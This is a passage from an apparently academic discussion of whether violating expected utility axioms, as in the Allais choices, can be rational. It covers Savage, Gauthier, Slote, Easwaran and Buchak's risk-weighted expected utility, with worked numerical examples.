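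One substantive disagreement remains. Sen can say that a promise binds the agent without making the promised act better. The agent may think the day would go better for everyone if she went to the lake, since her colleague has plenty of other helpers, and still think she isn't free to go. Her reason for helping then concerns what she may do rather than how good the outcome would be.

In the philosopher Joseph Heath's model, an agent chooses by adding how much she wants each outcome to how appropriate each action is. Suppose she has promised to help move furniture, which she values at 5, but would rather go to the lake, which she values at 8. If she gives keeping her promise 4 points for appropriateness and breaking it none, helping wins by 9 to 8. She goes against her ranking of outcomes but follows her ranking of actions. Expected utility theorists usually get the same result by including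 the broken promise in the description of the outcome.

So an agent who acts on a commitment can rationally depart from self-interest, and perhaps from her ranking of outcomes. She departs from her overall ranking only if she judges that going to the lake is better even after counting her promise, and still moves the furniture. But then she is hard to distinguish from Davidson's tooth-brusher. Messerli and Reuter reply that she differs because she believes she has good reasons to keep her promise. But if those reasons are good enough to justify helping, it is unclear why they don't put helping at the top of her ranking.

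### Slote's satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. It is usually understood as a rule about when to stop looking. David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality Within Reason*, imagines someone in a cafeteria who wants a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. An optimiser looks until she has considered every dish or run out of time, whereas a satisficer stops at the first dish that will do. The satisficer doesn't turn down anything she knows to be better. Simon said that if a firm has several satisfactory options, it will choose the best of those it knows about.

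Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, goes further and argues that a rational person may reject the better option even when it is right in front of him. In his example, a person who is neither hungry nor full in mid-afternoon has a refrigerator of free snacks next to his desk and knows he would enjoy one. He isn't dieting, busy or worried about spoiling his dinner, but he declines because he is fine as he is. Slote distinguishes this moderation from asceticism, since the moderate person wants to be satisfied, while an ascetic tries to minimize his satisfactions.

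An obvious objection is that a snack he doesn't want is not good for him at that moment. Slote thinks the snack is too trivial for us to tell, so he turns to a case where more is at stake. In a fairy tale, a man granted one wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He admits that he would be better off with more, but doesn't change his mind when the wish-granter asks whether he is sure. We don't usually think him a fool, and the tales don't portray him as one, though they are otherwise full of warnings about human folly.

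Philip Pettit pointed out that the man may be afraid of offending the wish-granter or of being corrupted by wealth, in which case he is seeking what is best for himself after all. Slote agrees that this is sometimes so, but sees no reason to think it always is. Another weakness of the example is that if the man can name any sum, there is no largest one, so even someone who wanted as much as possible would have to stop somewhere. A clearer test would offer him exactly two sums.

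Suppose Slote's moderate person takes the smaller of two sums and admits that the larger would make him better off. He has rejected what is better for him, but Slote describes him as having no desire to go beyond a certain point and even refusing to, so he doesn't rank the larger sum higher overall. Slote argues against the view that a rational person always seeks his own greatest good, and expected utility theory doesn't include that view. A utility function that gives the smaller sum the highest number fits the moderate person's preferences.

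Slote would have a counterexample to the theory if the man also judged the larger sum preferable overall and still took the smaller one. The man could then defend his choice only by saying that a good enough option needs no further justification. This is a coherent view of rationality, on which reasons can make an option acceptable without making it the best. But it doesn't explain why he should take the smaller sum when taking the larger one has no downside for him.

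### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier offers this missing kind of reason. Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, have harvests on successive days, as in an example of David Hume's. Each gains 3 from being helped and loses 1 by helping. If Ben helps Ann today and she helps him tomorrow, each ends up with 2. But once Ben has helped, Ann can get 3 by staying at home. If Ben expects her to do that, he won't help, and they both get 0.

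Gauthier recommends that Ann become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with people she expects to keep it too, even when breaking it would pay more. This is worth her while if others can judge her character well enough. Suppose Ben helps only if he thinks Ann will return the help, and he judges her correctly with probability q. If she keeps agreements, she gets 2 whenever he is right, or 2q on average. If she breaks them, she gets 3 whenever he is wrong, or 3(1 − q) on average. Keeping agreements is better if

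2q > 3(1 − q), and hence q > 0.6

So if Ben is right more than 60% of the time, Ann does better by her own standards if she is someone who will choose a lower-ranked option tomorrow.

In Gauthier's argument, we can stipulate that the numbers already include everything Ann cares about, so on the second day her total comparative evaluation puts staying at home first. In many real cases, this ranking could be a misdescription. Ann may care about keeping her word, or want Ben's help again next year, and she would then prefer to help him. Pointing this out doesn't answer Gauthier's argument, because the stipulated ranking already takes those concerns into account.

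A stronger reply is that the calculation supports having a certain character but doesn't justify the act. Derek Parfit described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber can't influence him with threats. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Similarly, it may be rational for Ann to make herself a person who keeps agreements but irrational for her to spend the second day in Ben's field. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

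Darwall finds a tension in Gauthier's position, which combines Kantian ideas with ideas based on value. He thinks that what leads Gauthier towards a theory of individual utility maximisation also threatens to undermine Gauthier's attack on that theory. For example, if Ann should keep agreements because doing so gets her more of what she values, then on the second day she could object that Ben has already helped her and that keeping this agreement will only leave her worse off.

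Hausman accepts that it may be rational to carry out a plan even when changing course looks better, because this saves deliberation and makes a person a predictable partner. But he adds that someone whose preferences already satisfy all the conditions should let those preferences determine her choices. Ann is rational to return the help only if her agreement is itself a reason to do so on the second day, even though by stipulation it doesn't change what she prefers. Defenders of resolute choice accept that a plan can give an agent such a reason.

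## The case that breaking an axiom is always an error

Someone who breaks an axiom still takes the option she prefers every time. Unlike someone who keeps an agreement she would prefer to break, she does not have to explain why she acted against her preferences. To show that she has made a mistake, her critics must find fault with the preferences themselves. They usually appeal to the sure-thing principle, which the Allais chooser violates and which Bradley counts among the few plausible requirements of rational preference.

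### Only one ticket will come up

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision that people accept so readily, except perhaps the requirement that preferences form an ordering.

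His full statement, which *Decision, Probability and Utility* (1988) reprints, also covers events that make no difference to the choice. Suppose an agent would definitely prefer g to f if she knew B was true, and would not prefer f to g if she knew B was false. Then she should prefer g, provided she doesn't regard B as virtually impossible.

In the Allais choices, Eleven and Ten both pay nothing on tickets 1–89, so if one of those tickets is drawn, it won't matter which option she took. Any reason for preferring one must come from tickets 90–100. The same is true of Sure and Mixed. On those eleven tickets, both pairs offer a choice between the same certain million and the same gamble, so she should choose the same way in both.

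The economist Paul Samuelson made the same case in 1952, with a coin toss in place of the tickets. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, traces Samuelson's argument to the idea that mutually exclusive outcomes cannot be complementary. A left glove is worth more to someone who also has the right one. But someone who takes the coin toss never gets both the heads prize and the tails prize, so neither can make the other more valuable.

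An Allais chooser might object that Sure guarantees she won't end up with nothing, an advantage that doesn't appear on any single ticket. Savage's defenders can ask when this guarantee would help her. If one of tickets 1–89 is drawn, she gets the million with Mixed too. If one of the others is drawn, she is choosing between the same prizes as in the second pair, where she was willing to gamble. This is a powerful reply to someone who cares only about what she ends up with, but it depends on the assumption that an act has no value beyond what it yields in each state. An agent who cares about the spread of an option's possible outcomes rejects that assumption.

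The argument could also look circular. Savage uses P2, his formal version of the principle, to define what an agent prefers supposing that an event happens. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that he therefore can't use this definition to justify P2. He has to rely on the everyday idea of preferring one thing to another on the assumption that something is true. That seems legitimate, because the businessman doesn't need to have heard of any axiom to say what he would do if the Republican won.

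### Savage changes his mind

Savage presented his axioms at a symposium on risk in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, Allais asked him to make the two choices, and Savage picked Sure and Ten, which contradicted his theory. (In Savage's later account the prizes are $500,000 and $2.5 million, half of those used here.) Savage thought that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory of rational choice must study the cases where it seems to give the wrong answer, and decide whether to keep his first impression or follow the theory.

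Allais had described the options by their probabilities. Savage redescribed them as a lottery with 100 tickets and set aside the 89 on which his choice would make no difference. He then asked himself whether he would exchange an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He found that he would not, so he kept his preference for Sure and switched from Ten to Eleven. He wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

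The principle didn't determine which choice he should change. If he had preferred the gamble to the gift, he would have kept Ten and switched from Sure to Mixed.

The philosopher John Broome doubts that people can reason their way to rationality by starting from a belief about what rationality requires. Someone may believe that her preferences ought to satisfy an axiom without having any pattern of reasoning that would get them there and that seems right to her. Reasoning also produces new attitudes, in Broome's account, but cannot remove old ones. Dietrich and colleagues ask whether Savage's correction runs into these problems, and reconstruct it in four stages:

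1. Savage begins with his lunchtime preference for Ten over Eleven.
2. Looking at the tickets, he finds that he prefers Eleven on the assumption that one of the eleven important tickets comes up, and that he is indifferent on the assumption that one of the others does. He also accepts that one of the eleven might come up.
3. He concludes that he would rather have Eleven.
4. He now has two opposite preferences, and when he notices this, the old one disappears.

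They conclude that Savage escapes Broome's objections. At the third stage he reasons from his preferences about the tickets rather than from a belief that P2 binds him. At the fourth he doesn't claim to have reasoned the old preference away. In an earlier passage on circular preferences, Savage said that when he looks at them side by side, he finds that at least one is no longer a preference.

The fourth stage is still the weak point, since it is unclear why Savage's preference for Ten disappeared while his preference for Eleven stayed. He reached the preference for Eleven by reasoning from an immediate liking for the gift, which was as unreflective as his first answer to Allais. He also hadn't misread anything at lunch, because Allais had given him every prize and probability. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage rejected the preference for Ten because he approved of the ticket layout, which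 matches how his own theory describes decisions.

Savage's comparison with buying a car has the same gap. A man about to pay $2,134.56 for a car is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage says the temptation was an error. But the man could equally decide that $93.85 looks large only when he considers it alone, and that he should buy the radio. Similarly, a 90% chance of nothing seems hardly worse than an 89% chance, while a small chance of nothing seems much worse than none. Savage doesn't explain why we should use the second comparison to correct the first.

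The ticket layout also depends on an assumption about which tickets win, because Allais specified how likely each prize was but not which tickets would win it. Suppose Ten wins on tickets 1–10 and Eleven on tickets 11–21. The probabilities are unchanged, but the two options now pay the same only on tickets 22–100, and the other 21 tickets no longer offer a choice between a certain million and a gamble, as they would need to for this pair to resemble the first. Savage could choose the convenient layout because his theory treats acts with the same probabilities of the same outcomes as equally good. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this the reduction principle, and suggests that the dispute between Savage and Allais could be about this principle and transitivity instead of independence. Someone who compares options ticket by ticket, because she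 expects to regret a choice that turns out worse than the alternative, has reason to reject the principle, but anyone who cares only about how likely each prize is has to accept any layout, including Savage's.

Savage's example shows that a person can correct an Allais preference through reasoning he finds convincing. For the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, behaviour is rational for someone if she doesn't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By this standard Savage made an error at lunch, but a person who understands his argument and keeps her original choices does not make one. Savage thought of the sure-thing principle as something like a law of logic, which binds people whether or not they accept it, but his own change of mind can't establish that it does.

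### Friedman and Savage on deliberate violation

Savage and the economist Milton Friedman also used the appeal of the axioms to support expected utility theory as a description of behaviour. In 1948 they had tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In 1952 they added what they called indirect evidence, arguing that the axioms are attractive on reflection and inviting the reader to agree that each "is not one he would deliberately violate". They took this as some reason to think people tend to avoid flagrant violations.

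Starmer objects that a claim about which principles people accept doesn't support a claim about how they behave. The argument also needs the premise that people rarely act against principles they believe they would not deliberately violate. A theory of how the mind makes choices might support that premise, but Friedman and Savage held that expected utility theory should be judged only by its predictions, whatever goes on in people's minds.

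Friedman and Savage also said that casual observation had offered many chances to contradict the axioms and had not done so. Starmer (2005), in *Normative notions in descriptive dialogues*, calls the argument "questionable and, at best, incomplete" and doubts that everyday life provides many such chances. The axioms mostly concern consistency between choices, so testing transitivity, for example, requires seeing the same person choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C. Imagining these choices is no substitute, because someone who has already decided that she would never violate transitivity will probably imagine herself obeying it.

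At lunch, Savage broke P2 without noticing and changed his choice once he had thought about it, which fits the claim that people don't break the axioms deliberately. Allais knew exactly what he was rejecting, so the claim isn't true of everyone. If it were true of nearly everyone, we could still treat most violations as mistakes by people's own standards. Psychologists have tested this by showing people Savage's argument and asking them to choose again.

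### The long run

Another defence of expected utility doesn't rely on the axioms. Suppose someone pays £0.40 for a bet that returns £1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. She gains £0.10 per bet on average. If she keeps making the bet, she will come out ahead if more than 40% of the tosses land heads. The probability that she won't come out ahead is 0.377 for ten tosses, 0.028 for 100, and less than one in a million for 1,000. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads is increasingly likely to be close to one half as the number of tosses grows. If utilities add up in the same way, then someone who always maximises expected utility will almost certainly get more utility in the long run than someone who follows another rule.

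According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a similar result holds for a series of different decision problems if they are independent of one another and the probabilities and utilities are not too extreme.

The assumption that outcomes add up is stronger than it looks. The same textbook describes a start-up that has a 20% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise loses it all, so the average return is double the stake. If an investor puts everything she has into ten such companies in turn, each result multiplies the one before, and a single failure bankrupts her. Her expected wealth at the end is 1,024 times what she started with, but her chance of avoiding bankruptcy is only about one in ten million. If she instead gets a new £100,000 to invest each year, her gains add up. Her chance of at least one success in ten years is then about 89%, and a single success gives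 her the £1 million she would have had by saving the money.

A defender can reply that the bankrupt investor maximised expected money, not expected utility, since a person's first thousand pounds usually matter more to her than her tenth million. That is fair, but the long-run argument then works only if the utility of a series of outcomes is the sum of their separate utilities. Representation theorems don't guarantee this, because an agent may satisfy every axiom and still think that a second holiday in Paris would add less to her life than the first.

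Even when outcomes do add up, Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, doubts that the argument can justify a single choice. A series of choices may be good overall even if some of them are bad, so the success of the series doesn't show that each choice is right. Easwaran compares this with rule utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if it follows a good rule. Critics attack that view for what it recommends in individual cases.

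Someone who could make the first Allais choice 100 times would get $100 million by always taking Sure. Always taking Mixed would get her $139 million on average, and very probably more than $100 million. She can accept all this and still take Sure when she has only one chance, because no later draws could make up for a bad one.

Lengthening the series doesn't remove the problem, since any finite series leaves some chance of a bad result. Always choosing the act with the best possible outcome gives the best possible total, and always choosing the safest act gives the highest guaranteed minimum. To prefer the policy that will very probably do well, we need a further principle. Choosing whatever will probably come out ahead isn't enough, because it can favor a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining 1 unit of utility and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Someone who takes this gamble ten times has about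 a 90% chance of coming out ahead, but she loses about 9 units each time on average. To reject it, she must weigh the size of the possible loss against its probability, and a principle for doing that is very close to the one the argument was supposed to prove.

### Starting from dominance

Easwaran starts with an agent who already has degrees of belief and values outcomes to different degrees, and derives what she ought to prefer. A realist about utility needs this kind of argument. For the probabilities, Easwaran relies on James Joyce's argument that degrees of belief which break the laws of probability are further from the truth than they need to be. Joyce's argument doesn't start from preferences among acts either.

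The first step is dominance, the principle that an agent ought to prefer act A to act B if A gives a better outcome in every state. This is hard to dispute, but it ranks few pairs of acts. For example, it can't rank $20 for certain against a bet that pays $30 if one party wins an election and $10 if the other does.

The second step adds cases where she ought to be indifferent. Two acts are equally good if they give the same outcomes in states that match in probability. For example, winning a prize if a coin lands heads is as good as winning the same prize if a die shows an odd number. Easwaran then assumes that if she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C. He also proves that, under suitable conditions, the added indifferences never contradict the preferences already established.

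These two steps don't rank a coin toss that pays 3 units on heads and nothing on tails against 1 unit for certain. Under the third step, an act stays equally good if we make it worse by some amount in one set of states and better by the same amount in another set with the same probability. Moving 1.5 units from heads to tails turns the coin toss into 1.5 units for certain, which is better than 1 in every state, so she ought to prefer the toss.

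Together, the steps yield every strict preference that expected utility theory requires between acts, provided the acts are defined on the same states and their utilities have upper and lower limits. Easwaran's proof also assumes that the agent can divide any event with positive probability into less probable ones.

Easwaran's theory even ranks some options with infinite expected utility. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. The game's expected utility is infinite, so expected utility theory doesn't determine whether adding one unit to every prize makes the game better. Easwaran's theory implies that it does, by dominance.

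Easwaran's steps leave other comparisons open, such as the one between a fixed sum and the Pasadena game, whose gains and losses have no definite average because their total depends on the order in which we add them. Outcomes can also be impossible to compare, as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood may be for someone who values them in very different ways. Easwaran doesn't claim that his steps include every preference that rationality requires, so further principles might settle some of these cases.

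He also leaves out a stronger form of dominance, on which an act is better if it gives a better outcome in some states and an equal one in the rest. With infinitely many states, this principle can conflict with trade-offs. Suppose an infinitely thin dart lands somewhere on a line, and an act yields 2 units if the dart hits the exact midpoint and nothing otherwise. Stronger dominance makes this act better than one that always yields nothing. But we can turn the second act into the first by two even trade-offs between the halves of the line, counting the midpoint with one half in the first trade and with the other half in the second.

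The disputed step for the Allais chooser is the one about trade-offs. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million are worth 0, 10 and 12 units to her.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Mixed** | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| **Mixed after trade-offs** | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| **Eleven** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Ten** | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Ten after trade-offs** | 0.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

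Taking 1.9 units from each of tickets 90–99 and sharing them among the other tickets makes Mixed better than Sure on every ticket. The same transfers make Ten better than Eleven on every ticket, so she ought to prefer Mixed to Sure and Ten to Eleven. If $5 million were worth only 10.5 units, similar transfers would favour Sure and Eleven. No values would favour both Sure and Ten.

She can accept dominance and matching probabilities and still reject these trade-offs. If she cares especially about how badly an option could turn out, gaining a unit on ticket 100 in Mixed matters more to her than losing a unit on a ticket that pays $5 million. Easwaran recognises that his trade-off rule conflicts with Buchak's theory, which allows this attitude. He suspects that a modified rule would fit the theory, but he doesn't work one out.

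## The case for caring about risk itself

Allais believed that a rational person may care especially about how badly an option could turn out. Buchak has since developed this idea into a full theory of choice, as an alternative to expected utility.

### Allais on the rational person

Allais meant his choices to challenge expected utility theory as a standard of rationality, as Mongin shows from the proceedings of the 1952 Paris conference, though economists usually cite them as evidence that the theory describes people badly. Almost everyone at the conference already agreed that the theory was false of actual people. Samuelson, who defended it, called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of behaviour and claimed only that it was interesting as a standard. Allais replied that the problem was whether a rational man should follow the theory, and that it lay "here and nowhere else".

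Allais defined a rational person as one who ranks her options consistently and uses objective probabilities where they exist. She also prefers one lottery to another if it gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize, and a better chance of reaching some. He pointed out that these conditions don't entail expected utility. Its defenders could answer that his definition was too weak, just as he thought theirs too strong. So he proposed to observe the choices of people who understand probability and whom everyone considers rational. He called this "the experimental definition of rationality", and claimed that very prudent people of this kind take Sure and then Ten.

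Allais gave two reasons for their choices. One is the appeal of security, which only Sure provides. The other is that outcomes which exclude each other can be complementary, which Samuelson denied. Eleven chances in a hundred of winning a million can be worth more when the other 89 also bring a million, because together they make it certain, than when the other 89 bring nothing.

Mongin doubts that these reasons can show that the Allais choices are rational if rationality means only consistency. Consistency neither requires nor forbids a strong liking for certainty, just as with a liking for money. The reasons can rebut the charge that the Allais chooser is irrational, but Allais was tempted by the stronger claim that a very prudent person would be irrational to obey independence. Mongin finds the beginnings of an argument for this claim in Allais's idea that a rational person follows general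 rules she is prepared to answer for. The argument would work only if her rule permitted the Allais choices and no others. Either way, she needs a rule that covers more than two choices.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, develops such a rule by rewriting expected utility. Arrange an option's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The agent is certain to get at least the utility of the worst. To this she adds each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by the probability of getting that outcome or better:

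EU = u(x₁) + P(x₂ or better)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(xₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

This gives the same number as the usual formula. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, applies a function r to each of the probabilities:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better))·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ))·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. Suppose a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Its expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. If r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375. This is lower because the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the minimum.

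The rule separates three attitudes. Utility measures how much the agent values each outcome, and probability measures how likely she thinks it is. The risk function r measures how far she will accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. Two people may agree that each extra dollar is worth the same and that a coin is fair, yet disagree about how much a toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth. It is worth $50 to someone with r(p) = p, who is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and $25 to someone with r(p) = p².

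At the extremes, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome if r is 0 for every probability below 1, and only the best if r is 1 for every probability above 0.

Buchak denies that r is a kind of belief or desire. A cautious agent doesn't think the coin is likely to land badly for her, and she needn't dislike risk as she might dislike cold weather. She has to decide how to pursue her aims when she can't be sure of achieving them, and her utilities and probabilities don't settle whether a secure moderate gain serves those aims better than a chance of a large one. Expected utility theory requires everyone to choose the higher average utility. Buchak thinks people may rationally decide this for themselves, just as they may choose their own ends.

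### The Allais choices under the new rule

Let r(p) = p², and let $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, so each step up adds one unit.

| Option | Risk-weighted calculation | REU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sure** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mixed** | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| **Eleven** | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| **Ten** | 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The agent takes Sure over Mixed and Ten over Eleven, whereas an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take Mixed and Ten.

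In both pairs, the safer option raises her probability of winning something by one percentage point. The rise from 99% to 100% in the first pair increases r by 0.0199, while the rise from 10% to 11% in the second increases it by only 0.0021. The percentage point that makes winning certain therefore counts more than nine times as much, which captures Allais's point about security.

The result doesn't depend on the exact utilities. With this r, she makes both Allais choices whenever going from nothing to $5 million adds between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much utility as going from nothing to $1 million. Above that range she takes Mixed because the large prize is worth the risk, and below it she takes Eleven because the large prize is hardly better than the small one.

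The rule also satisfies Allais's definition of rationality. As long as r always increases with probability, improving the chance of a good outcome makes an option better.

The economist John Quiggin had proposed a rule of the same form in 1982, for choices where the probabilities are given. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a related rule for agents who may have no definite probabilities. Thoma notes that most such alternatives began as descriptions of behaviour that need not be rational. Buchak presents her rule as an account of rational choice, and it combines the agent's own probabilities with a separate attitude to risk.

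### A rival theorem

Risk-weighted expected utility has its own representation theorem. Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function and one risk function represent those preferences, together with a utility function unique up to positive affine transformation. Her proof combines earlier results by Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker and by Mark Machina and Schmeidler.

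Most of her axioms also appear in a matching theorem for expected utility. The main difference concerns trade-offs. Consider an agent who compares these bets on a fair coin:

| | First bet | Second bet | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | $10 on heads, $150 on tails | $0 on heads, $170 on tails | Indifferent |
| **Pair 2** | $110 on heads, $150 on tails | $100 on heads, $170 on tails | Indifferent |
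| **Pair 3** | $10 on heads, $50 on tails | $0 on heads, $70 on tails | Indifferent |
| **Pair 4** | $110 on heads, $50 on tails | $100 on heads, $70 on tails | Prefers the second |

In each pair, the first bet pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. Pairs 1 and 2 suggest that going from $0 to $10 matters as much to her as going from $100 to $110, since each makes up for the same loss on tails. Unrestricted tradeoff consistency, the expected utility axiom, requires the two improvements to be interchangeable everywhere. Because she is indifferent in pair 3, the axiom would also require her to be indifferent in pair 4.

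Her actual preferences fit Buchak's rule if each dollar is worth the same to her and r(½) = ⅓. In the first three pairs, heads is the worse result, so the extra $10 raises her minimum, which makes up for losing $20 from her maximum. In pair 4, tails is the worse result. The extra $10 now raises her maximum and losing $20 lowers her minimum, so the first bet scores 70 and the second 80. Buchak compares this to thinking that we may take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse.

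Buchak weakens the axiom so that it applies only when all the bets rank heads and tails in the same order. Buchak also adds another axiom, strong comparative probability, to rule out a reading which the weaker axiom leaves open, that the agent is a pessimist who thinks heads more likely whenever it would be bad for her. Under this added axiom, if the agent prefers to have the better of two prizes depend on one event rather than another, she must have the same preference for any other pair of prizes, whatever she gets if neither event happens. Her beliefs therefore stay the same when the prizes change.

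We cannot use a representation theorem to choose between maximising expected utility and maximising Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, because both rules have one. An expected utility maximiser even satisfies Buchak's axioms, with r(p) = p. Her theorem also shares a difficulty with Savage's, since both use constant acts to compare outcomes.

Savage's defenders still ask how the guarantee in Sure could help someone when its benefit doesn't appear in any single ticket. Buchak can reply without treating the guarantee as an extra prize. Because the agent doesn't know which ticket will come up, she needs a way to combine what the tickets would give her, and looking at them one at a time doesn't provide one. Buchak concludes that the burden is on her opponents to show why everyone should combine them by averaging. This reply explains how an Allais chooser can value only outcomes and still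 reject the sure-thing principle. It doesn't show that rejecting the principle is reasonable, and many people who find the principle obvious will think they have already met that burden.

### Whether the utility curve is enough

The usual explanation of caution, that extra money is worth less the more one has, may not fit everyone. Buchak imagines two people who both prefer $50 for sure to a coin toss between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk going home with nothing. Expected utility theory gives both of them a utility curve that flattens as money increases, which seems to describe Alice but not Bob. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, notes that each extra dollar could be worth less than the last even to someone who loves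 the thrill of gambling.

A constructivist can reply that Bob's utilities are whatever fits his preferences, however he describes his feelings. But a utility curve that explains one choice also constrains others. Buchak cites a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose an expected utility maximiser's curve never gets steeper and, whatever her wealth, she would refuse a coin toss that loses her $100 or wins her $110. Rabin proved that she must also refuse a toss that loses her $1,000 or wins any sum at all.

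If she refuses the small bet, the $110 she could win must be worth no more to her than the $100 she could lose, so each dollar won is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. Since her utility curve never gets steeper, an additional dollar loses at least one eleventh of its value every time she becomes $210 richer. These losses compound, so by the time she is $21,000 richer, another dollar is worth less than one ten-thousandth of what it was, and the utility she can gain from a prize of any size is limited.

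Rabin also has results that don't assume she refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, which one could object that nobody does. If she would refuse a toss between losing $100 and winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 she must refuse to risk $4,000 for an equal chance of winning $635,670.

Under Buchak's rule, refusing small bets has no such consequence. If each dollar is worth the same to an agent and r(½) = ¼, she refuses a coin toss that risks $100 to win $110, but accepts one that risks $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds $3,000. Demanding three dollars for every dollar at risk is still very cautious, but a milder attitude would also lead her to refuse the $110 bet, since she does so whenever r(½) is below about 0.48. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) likewise takes Rabin's theorem as a reason to consider theories such as Buchak's. However, the theorem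 shows only that the curve can't explain all of people's caution, not that the rest is rational.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) discusses the philosopher James Joyce's suggestion that Allais choosers maximise expected utility but have two irrational tendencies. They give losses more weight than equal gains, and the way someone describes a choice affects what they count as a loss. The offer of a sure million, for example, may lead them to treat the million as already theirs.

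Buchak accepts that this may be true of some people and cites a small 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money. Of 38 participants, 14 made the Allais choices, and seven of these explained both answers. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed them. Seven people are too few to show how common each motive is, but the results suggest that the same pair of choices can come from a considered attitude to risk or from a shifting sense of loss.

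Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can.

### How other risks affect a choice

Under Buchak's rule, the value of a gamble depends on the other risks in the agent's life. Suppose utility equals money and r(p) = p². The agent is offered a coin toss that loses her 1 or wins her 2. On its own, the toss has a value of −1 + ¼ × 3 = −0.25, so she refuses it.

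Now suppose she already faces an unrelated coin toss that will lose or win her 10. If she refuses the new bet, her position scores −10 + ¼ × 20 = −5. If she accepts, she has equal chances of −11, −8, 9 and 12, which score

−11 + 0.75² × 3 + 0.5² × 17 + 0.25² × 3 = −4.875

So she accepts a bet that she would otherwise refuse, although the other toss does not affect its outcome. For an expected utility maximiser who values each unit of money equally, the new bet always adds 0.5. Other risks can matter to an expected utility maximiser who does not value each unit equally, but she can still replace any uncertain prize with its expected utility without changing her decision. Buchak's agent cannot do this in general, because how much an uncertain prize contributes depends on the rest of the gamble.

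Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg use this feature against Buchak's own example. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because a millionaire may still fall ill, lose a friend or make a bad investment. The sure million is therefore a gamble too. They replace each of the three sums with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the original utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and test risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ. If the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, no value of x produces both Allais choices. If it is 0.1, values of x between 2.05 and 2.9 produce them. But then the centre of the curve for the million is ten standard deviations above the centre of the curve for no money, so the agent must be almost certain that the million will give her a better life than she could otherwise expect.

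Buchak replies that the curves should be lopsided. A million dollars will probably make life very good, with a small chance that it won't, while life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance that it will be wonderful. She also lowers the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3. With r(p) = p², she can then recover both Allais choices with a spread of up to 0.17. At that spread, there is a 0.3% chance that life with the million falls below 0.5.

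This reply is weaker than it seems. The 0.17 is the curve's scale parameter, not its standard deviation, which is only about 0.106 because the curve is skewed. On this curve, the chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is about one in three million, which is too low given the risk of serious illness or ruin.

Buchak also argues that we should take the Allais choices at face value. Someone considering a trolley problem is supposed to ignore the possibility that a person on the track will jump clear. Similarly, someone considering the Allais choices should treat the sums of money as stand-ins for things that are valuable in themselves. People make similar choices about health and grades. If the prizes really are final, the reasoning in favour of Sure and Ten is sound and the theory captures it. Otherwise, people are misapplying reasoning that is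 sound elsewhere.

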